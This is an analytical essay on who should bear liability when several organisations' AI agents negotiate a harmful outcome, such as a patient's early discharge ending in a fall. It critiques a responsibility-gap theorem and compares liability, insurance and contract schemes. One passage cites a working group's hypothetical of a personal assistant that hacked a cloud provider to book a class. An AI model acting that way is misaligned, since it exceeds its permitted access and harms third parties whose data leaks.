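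The proof first argues that the agents' autonomy limits everyone's foresight, so that κᵢ ≤ 1 − a for each member. Since no share can exceed foresight, no share can exceed 1 − a either. The proof then picks an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect, so only the loop's members can have shares. Their total is at most

|C| × (1 − a)

Completeness requires this total to reach 1, which is possible only if

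a ≤ 1 − 1/|C|

For a loop of three, the threshold is 2/3. If a is 0.8, each member's share is at most 0.2, so the three together can bear at most 0.6, and at least 0.4 is left unassigned. The contradiction does not depend on the condition that one share must be substantial.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that above the threshold, no audit trail or oversight board can remove the unassigned responsibility unless it also makes the agents less autonomous. Their invented hospital system scores 0.175 and their invented group of trading agents 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667. The trading system crosses it only after they raise its autonomy to 0.7, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

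Oddly, the formula also makes responsibility easier to share out as members are added, whereas Thompson worried that more hands make it harder. A loop of ten has a threshold of 0.9, so with autonomy at 0.8 its members could together bear up to 10 × 0.2 = 2, twice what completeness requires.

### Does the proof work?

The weak step in the proof is the claim that autonomy limits foresight. The proof relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the agents' reasoning is hidden, a doctor's knowledge may share little information with the outcome. The proof's next step is that the doctor must assign the outcome a low probability, but this does not follow.

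Suppose a hospital's agents agree on an early discharge in 90% of cases. A nurse who knows nothing about how they reason can still predict an early discharge with a probability of 0.9. But with autonomy at 0.8, the theorem would cap the nurse's foresight at 0.2. At full autonomy the cap would be zero, which would mean that nobody could foresee even an everyday event.

The paper's appendix contains a better formula, which limits foresight to the outcome's ordinary probability plus a term that depends on shared information. With no shared information, the nurse's limit would be 0.9, as it should be. The main argument leaves out the ordinary probability. With it restored, if three members each have a foresight of 0.9, their limits add up to 2.7 and the contradiction disappears.

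A repaired theorem might still hold for uncommon outcomes, since the limits would then be low. But for such outcomes, the cap on shares can leave most of the responsibility unassigned even when people negotiate every term. In the earlier calculation, one transfer in 500 ended in a fall. If each owner knew only that figure, its foresight would be 0.002, and the three owners could together bear 0.6% of the responsibility, leaving 99.4% unassigned.

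This also undermines the paper's claim that responsibility can always be shared out in full below the threshold. That half of the result requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 1, which Tibebu and Shemtaga assert without proving. In the example of the falls, the total is 0.006.

The paper's simulations can't justify these steps. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random networks of five people and five AI agents and calculated each network's autonomy, threshold and leftover responsibility. Every network with a loop above the threshold had a leftover, and every network below it had none. The result could hardly have been different, because the formula for the leftover, 1 − |C| × (1 − a), is positive exactly when autonomy exceeds the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the simulations check the model's internal consistency and don't test it against real systems.

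### Would the theorem apply to the discharge case?

Even a sound version of the theorem would not cover the discharge case, because only software exchanged offers. People set the limits beforehand and didn't respond to the agents' proposals. The theorem, which is about missing responsibility, could apply if a nurse reviewed each proposal and the agents revised it in response, but this would also add a person who could have prevented the harm.

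The model also assigns shares of responsibility to AI agents. In a loop of one doctor and two agents with autonomy at 0.8, the doctor could bear at most 0.2, and up to 0.4 would fall on software, which cannot pay compensation or apologise. The hospital that bought the software has no share unless someone adds it to the model.

Courts don't limit liability according to how likely the harm seemed beforehand. A driver who runs a red light may have only a 1% chance of hitting someone, but if it happens, the driver is liable for the whole injury. Likewise, liability for the fall at night depends on whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, even if it was improbable.

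*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this approach by treating foresight as a yes-or-no test. A party that could not reasonably have foreseen the harm gets no share. The others get shares in proportion to how much each raised the probability of harm. Anything left goes to institutions, such as those that set standards or certify products, if they had the power to close the gap and failed to use it. The shares add up to 100% by definition, so the total doesn't show that a regulator deserves whatever the owners don't bear.

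The Shapley value avoids a leftover of this kind without capping anyone's share. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to two self-driving cars that approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. A crash would therefore have been 12% likely even if both had braked (0.2 × 0.6), and their failure to brake raised this to 100%. The Shapley value assigns 64 of the added 88 percentage points to the first car and 24 to the second. The first car gets more because braking was more likely to stop it.

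The missing 12 points represent a risk that neither car could have avoided, so they are not a responsibility gap. The case is much like that of a patient who falls despite having every reasonable protection. A total below 100% can therefore mean that part of the harm was bad luck.

Measures of responsibility also don't all have to add up to one. Du and Chen's causal grades can total 3 for three owners, and under joint and several liability, each owner can owe the patient the full €300,000. Legally, shares have to add up only when the owners divide the compensation among themselves. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite joint liability as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability that they think highly autonomous systems will need. Their result therefore counts at most against dividing responsibility into individual shares, which the patient's claim doesn't require.

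### A chain with no unique end

Burgess's *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026) uses promise theory, which describes systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. A sender can offer something, but the receiver decides whether to accept it. Burgess calls this the downstream principle and concludes that responsibility for a choice lies with whoever accepts the offer.

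In a single agent built on a language model, the model might suggest deleting a file, and the software around it decides whether to do so. That software is downstream of the model, so it is responsible for acting on a bad suggestion. Burgess says the agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service.

The principle works well when offers go in one direction, but in a negotiation they go both ways. The hospital's agent accepted the insurer's refusal to pay for a nurse, the insurer's agent accepted the date, and the facility's agent accepted a patient without night cover. Each agent was downstream of the others at some point, so following the chain leads back to where it started.

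Burgess writes that in a system of many AI agents, a chain of responsibility may have no unique end, because the parties may not share one set of rules for tracing it. Courts would then have to weigh the intentions and policies of several parties and reach a compromise. His argument is conceptual, without a proof or an experiment.

His claim is more modest than the theorem's and fits the discharge case better. The chain in that case could reasonably stop at the hospital, the insurer or the facility, and a court can hold all three owners liable without choosing one.

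However, the downstream principle is a poor guide to what outsiders are owed. It makes sense to hold the person at the end of the chain responsible if they are a customer who knowingly accepted a risky service. The patient was the last to receive the result of the negotiation, but it makes no sense to hold the patient responsible, because three organisations arranged the discharge through their software and nobody offered the patient a choice.

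## Which proposed ways of allocating liability hold up?

Courts could hold all three owners in the discharge case liable under existing rules, but the patient would have to prove that each owner owed a duty, was careless and contributed to the fall. Several proposals would change who pays, who has to prove what, or who must act beforehand. Five questions help to compare them. Does the patient get the full €300,000? Is there an obvious defendant? What must the patient prove? Who bears the loss if an owner is insolvent? Does any owner have a reason to prevent the next fall?

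Answering the last question requires some economics, because a rule can compensate every patient and still leave the owners unwilling to pay for a sensible precaution.

### Why sharing the bill can weaken precautions

In the earlier estimate, one in 500 transfers of this kind ended in a fall costing €300,000. Over 50 transfers, the expected loss is €30,000, with roughly a 10% chance of one such fall. Suppose any one of the owners could remove this risk by spending €15,000 on a check that blocks early discharges without night cover. The check costs half the expected loss, so somebody should buy it.

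If the law makes each of three owners strictly liable for a third of any loss, none of them will buy a €15,000 check that would cut the expected loss by €30,000. The buyer would save only €10,000 in expected liability. The other two would save the same amount without paying anything, so each owner would rather wait for another to buy it.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982. If people produce a result together and their rewards depend only on that result, no way of dividing all of it among them gives each of them enough reason to do their part. His solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the whole. After a fall, each owner might pay €300,000, with one payment going to the patient and the other two to the state. An owner acting alone would then save €30,000 by buying the check. But together the owners would pay three times the harm,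 which could lead them to give up useful early discharges or conceal falls.

Holmström assumed that nobody outside the team can see what each member did, but a court sometimes can. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), Steven Shavell showed that a negligence rule can restore the incentive that shared strict liability weakens, because an owner who took reasonable care pays nothing. If the hospital were the only careless owner, it would face the whole expected €30,000, so it would buy the check. This works only if the court recognises afterwards that the check was available and worth its price.

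It also has to be clear which owner was responsible for the check. If a court found all three owners careless for omitting it and divided the loss equally, each would again have to spend €15,000 to save €10,000. A negligence rule therefore works best when an earlier rule or agreement has assigned the check to one owner. The owners could also split the cost, each paying €5,000 to save €10,000, but they would have to agree on this before their agents negotiated.

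### Every owner liable for the whole loss

IMDA's working group compared fault and strict liability using its example of the personal assistant that hacked a cloud provider to book a class. Under a fault-based rule, it was doubtful whether any company owed a duty of care to the strangers whose data leaked. The company that built the assistant might have been best placed to stop the hacking, but recognising a duty to such distant strangers could mean owing one to the world at large. Everyone involved might also have taken reasonable care, which would leave the victims without compensation.

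Under the strict alternative, a law would define a group of companies, such as the model's developer, the company that built the system and the deployer. A victim could claim compensation from any of them without proving fault. The companies would then divide the compensation among themselves, partly according to how much control each had.

If such a law covered every deployer, the patient could claim €300,000 from the hospital by proving that the negotiated discharge caused the fall. The hospital could then rely on a contribution claim against the insurer, because it would no longer matter whether the insurer owed a duty of care. If the shares were equal and the facility were insolvent, the hospital and the insurer would each end up paying €150,000.

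Some members of the group feared this would create open-ended liability. Lawmakers have usually reserved strict liability for dangerous activities and defective products, whose risks have fairly clear limits, whereas harm from agents can spread unpredictably. Companies might stay out of some markets to avoid that liability. Other members saw a parallel with *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English case that made a landowner strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from the land. Not everyone accepted that agents are dangerous in that sense.

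Another objection was that strict liability treats a company that tested its agent thoroughly like one that did not. The reply within the group was that both had released an agent they knew to be unpredictable. A careful company also gains under strict liability because it pays for fewer accidents. In the discharge case, the division by three, not strict liability, removes the reason to buy the check.

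The group considered compromises, including limiting strict liability to high-risk uses and capping what each company owes, either at a fixed amount or according to how far it is from the harm. Either kind of cap could hurt this patient. If each owner owed at most €100,000 and the facility were insolvent, the patient would receive €200,000. A cap based on distance might release the insurer entirely, because its refusal affected the patient only through what the hospital and the facility did.

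### Shares that follow measured contribution

Under proportional fault, each owner would owe only its agent's share of the damages. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formal tool for dividing responsibility for errors among the agents in a chain of delegation. Srinivasan lists proportional fault as one of three options for lawmakers, alongside joint and several liability and a presumption against the coordinating agent's developer.

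Dividing liability by Shapley values would make each owner owe €100,000 in the basic version. The patient would have to sue all three owners, pay experts to establish the shares, and go without an owner's share if that owner could not pay.

This appeals to the owners because none of them pays for another's act. But the patient is least able to reconstruct the negotiation. Measurement fits better in the contribution claims that follow, after the patient has been paid. It would also do little for prevention, because equal thirds are the same shares under which no owner bought the check.

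In the US, dividing a loss by fault can also take the patient's own conduct into account. The rules vary by state, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a person who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing in a negligence claim. Twelve states reduce the damages in proportion to the person's fault, however large it is. Another 33 also reduce them in proportion, but ten of these bar the claim once the person's fault reaches 50%, and the rest bar it at 51%.

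A patient who was 20% to blame for ignoring an instruction to ring for help would therefore receive nothing in Alabama and up to €240,000 in most other states. Haykel mainly worries that developers will blame the people who instruct their agents. That argument is weaker here because the patient never instructed an agent.

### Rules that look for a coordinator

Srinivasan's presumption would make the developer of the coordinating agent primarily responsible unless the developer could show otherwise. Where one agent picks the specialists, the victim would know whom to sue without having to work out which specialist made the mistake. The developer would also have a reason to choose specialists carefully and keep good records.

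The three agents in the discharge case were peers with equal standing, and none coordinated the others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes such peers from an orchestrating agent and its sub-agents. A court might presume that whichever agent opened the exchange was the coordinator, but every owner would then prefer to wait for someone else's agent to make contact. In this case, the presumption would also fall on a software company, although the hospital wrote the mandate and decided that nobody would read the deal.

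Much of the DeepMind framework also concerns chains of delegation. If agent A delegates a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, A has no contract with C, so A holds B liable for C's mistakes and B recovers its losses from C. In a long chain, the person who made the original request cannot realistically check the last agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", contractual stopping points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask its human principal for new authority. Irreversible tasks would need stricter firebreaks.

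An agent can't pay damages, so the first option must mean that its owner or provider accepts the liability. With that correction, the firebreak can work between peers. The hospital's agent could have one at the point where it gives up day 7. If the hospital has agreed in advance to answer for the whole transfer, including what the insurer and the facility do, it faces the full €30,000 and has good reason to buy the check. Otherwise the agent must wait for a nurse, who then has a chance to ask about the night.

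A firebreak protects whoever delegated the task, but the patient did not delegate it, so a statute or a contract term would have to give the patient the right to rely on the firebreak. The framework's other financial safeguard has the same limit. An agent's side puts up a stake that it can lose if the agent's work proves faulty, but only the delegator can challenge the work, and must do so within a fixed period and post a matching bond.

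### One party that pays first

IMDA's working group was concerned that disputes over contribution could take a long time because they depend on complex technical evidence. One solution it discussed was to make a single company pay the victim and recover money from the others later. A law could choose that company for its financial strength or its closeness to the harm. In the discharge case, those criteria might select different owners, because the hospital is closest to the patient but the statutory insurer may have more money.

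The patient would do well under either choice. The owner who paid would bear the cost of pursuing the others and the risk that they were insolvent. A hospital that could always recover two thirds of the loss quickly and cheaply would save only €10,000 by buying the check. As recovery gets harder, the hospital's own expected loss approaches €30,000, so an inconvenient contribution system can strengthen its incentive to buy the check.

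Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) treats British law on self-driving vehicles as a model for AI agents. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a designated company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which answers to regulators for how the vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while it is driving itself.

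A similar law for negotiating agents would require each agent to have a designated company and an insurance policy before it could make a deal, but the law would not need a coordinator. Under the 2018 Act, an insurer is liable even if the vehicle it insures only partly caused the accident, so by analogy the patient could claim from any of the three agents' insurers.

Interface would also move liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. At the lowest two of its five levels, the user supervises narrow tasks and remains largely liable. At the highest, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and its developer bears much more of the liability. This part of the model is harder to transfer from cars. A manufacturer determines how autonomously a car can drive, but a hospital decides whether anyone reads its agent's deals. If liability shifted to the developer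 when the hospital stopped having a nurse read them, the hospital would have a reason to stop.

### Contracts before the agents may deal

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations settle liability before their agents exchange any offers. A public register would tie each agent to a legal person, and organisations would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The organisations would also sign a contract whose clauses software can read. A separate program alongside each agent would check every legally significant act against those clauses and allow it, refuse it or refer it to someone else.

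The contract would specify which dealings are allowed, who bears which risks, and whether a guarantee, an escrow account or insurance backs the promises. High-risk dealings would need a more detailed agreement. One type of clause allows an act only if it passes a set number of the parties' checks, possibly all of them.

If the three owners had agreed in a contract that nobody leaves before day 7 without night cover, their software would have blocked this discharge. They could also have used the contract to split the cost of the €15,000 check. The owners contract as equals, so they don't need a coordinator.

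Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on the drafting. If the contract contained only separate limits for the date and the nurse, the same unsafe deal would pass all three checks. Blycha and colleagues also accept that outsiders must rely on the common law unless the contract covers harm to them. They describe the relationship between such contracts and the common law as their most significant unresolved legal question. The owners could give patients a direct claim on the guarantee, but they have little commercial reason to do so unless a regulator requires it. The system was still being tested in simulation in November 2026.

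Hospitals could adopt a looser form of shared responsibility. Li and colleagues briefly suggest that their proposed network of diagnostic agents might follow the precedent of clinical guidelines used at several sites. The institutions would be collectively responsible for the quality of the shared knowledge, and each provider for applying it to its own patients.

On that model, the hospital and the facility would be responsible for the patient's care, and all three owners would be responsible for any rules they wrote together. The patient would still not know whom to sue for a bad rule, or for how much. The guideline analogy also depends on the institutions wanting the same thing, but the insurer wants a cheaper discharge. Collective responsibility would not be worth much to a patient unless the owners had a joint body with its own money.

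### Insurance, funds and immunity

Liability rules can't make an insolvent company pay. They also give companies with few assets less incentive to prevent harm, as Shavell pointed out in 1986. If the facility has only €60,000 to lose, a 10% risk of a fall has an expected cost to it of at most €6,000, however serious the injury.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents could be required to take out insurance or post a bond before certification. It would place responsibility on whoever is best positioned to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Its detailed list mostly covers misconduct, such as agents acting outside their permissions or users giving fraudulent instructions. A case in which three agents all stay within their limits fits that list poorly, although a court might stretch the entry for "unsafe automation" to cover it.

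Insurance can pay the patient and still weaken prevention. An owner with full cover and a flat premium saves nothing by buying the check. An underwriter that can verify the check could offer a discount, but its size depends on the number of policies. If three separate policies each cover a third of the loss, the check saves each underwriter €10,000, which is too little to fund the €15,000 check. Under a single policy for the whole exchange, the check would save the underwriter €30,000, which is more than it costs, and the patient would have one place to claim.

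A no-fault fund, another option in Haykel's report, would compensate people quickly without deciding who was to blame, even when everybody had taken reasonable care. If one transfer in 500 led to a fall costing €300,000, a levy of €600 per transfer would cover the claims but not administrative costs. Owners with and without the check would pay the same levy, unless the fund adjusted it or recovered money from careless owners. Someone would have to investigate fault to recover that money, but the patient would not have to wait for the result.

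Haykel also examines two 2025 bills that would protect developers from lawsuits in return for openness. California's SB 813 would let private bodies audit and certify developers, who would then have a defence against personal injury claims. The federal RISE Act would protect developers that publish detailed documentation from liability for errors made while licensed professionals use their systems. The professionals would be responsible for the results.

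Either law could leave the patient with one fewer party to sue. Under the RISE Act, adding a nurse to approve the deal might move responsibility from the developer to the nurse. Haykel warns that auditors who depend on developers for business may compete by being lenient, that an audit can become outdated within months, and that developers with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

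### The schemes compared

The comparison below uses the basic version of the discharge case, in which the facility is insolvent and has insurance only if the scheme requires it. The last column shows who would have had a reason to buy the €15,000 check when all three owners were still solvent.

| Scheme | What the patient receives | Whom the patient claims from | What the patient must prove | Who bears the facility's share | Who would buy the check |
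|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with joint liability | €300,000 if a solvent owner is liable | Any careless owner | Duty, carelessness and causation | The other liable owners | An owner that expects to be the only careless one |
| Strict joint liability of all deployers | €300,000 | Any owner | Causation | Hospital and insurer | Nobody acting alone, if shares are equal |
| Measured shares | €200,000 | Each owner separately | Causation and each share | Patient | Nobody acting alone, if shares are equal |
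| Presumption against the coordinator's developer | Uncertain | No clear defendant | Which agent coordinated | Uncertain | Nobody, without a coordinator |
| Firebreak, with the hospital accepting liability | €300,000 if the patient can enforce it | Hospital | Causation and the hospital's acceptance | Hospital | Hospital |
| One owner pays first | €300,000 | The named owner | Causation, if liability is strict | The named owner, at least at first | The named owner, if recovery is difficult |
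| Designated companies with compulsory insurance | €300,000, within policy limits | Any agent's insurer | That the agent helped cause the fall | Insurers | Depends on how insurers share the loss |
| Contracts before dealing | Depends on tort law and any guarantee | Liable owners or the guarantor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the guarantee | All three, by splitting the cost |
| Collective institutional responsibility | Uncertain | No defined body | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unclear |
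| One no-fault policy for the exchange | €300,000, within policy limits | The underwriter | Injury and causation | Underwriter | The owners, if the premium reflects the check |
| No-fault fund | Whatever the fund allows | The fund | Injury and causation | Contributors to the fund | Nobody, if the levy is flat |

Strict joint liability is the simplest way to compensate the patient, but it does not by itself ensure that anyone pays for the check. The firebreak and the single policy do both, because each assigns the whole loss to one party before the agents start to bargain. Neither needs a coordinator, but someone has to volunteer to bear the loss or a regulator has to require it. Contracts agreed beforehand can prevent the fall at the lowest cost, but they protect the patient only if a legal duty backs them.

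### Is existing law enough?

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that US negligence and product liability law needs only targeted changes, and that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume. On this view, developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply and spread the cost through their prices, while users who understand an agent's risks should be liable for using it recklessly. Heavy liability could also delay tools that would later benefit people who never paid for them. Most members of IMDA's group likewise thought the common law could deal with many cases, although they expected claimants to face high costs of proof.

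One of Herbosch's proposed changes would borrow "loss of chance" from medical malpractice law. If careful conduct would have had a 40% chance of preventing a €300,000 injury, the victim would receive €120,000. Under the usual civil standard, the victim would receive nothing, because the carelessness probably made no difference. The change could help a patient who fell but couldn't prove that a night nurse would have prevented it. It would be hard to adopt in England, where in 2005 the House of Lords refused to extend loss of chance to a medical injury.

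Haykel suggests a different adjustment, in which the law would presume the developer liable if victims showed that their injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or good industry practice. The developer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it had reasonable safeguards. The presumption would help the patient only after checking whole deals had become industry practice, since each of these agents did what its designers intended.

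In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, which a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley attributed partly to the lack of agreed standards on who is liable. They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that it may face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

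Herbosch's argument is strongest when one agent has one developer and one user, because it is then fairly clear who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When three owners could each have paid for the same check, a court can't decide which of them should have done so until someone has been hurt. Its ruling may guide later negotiations, but before that ruling each owner can reasonably hope that the check is another owner's job.
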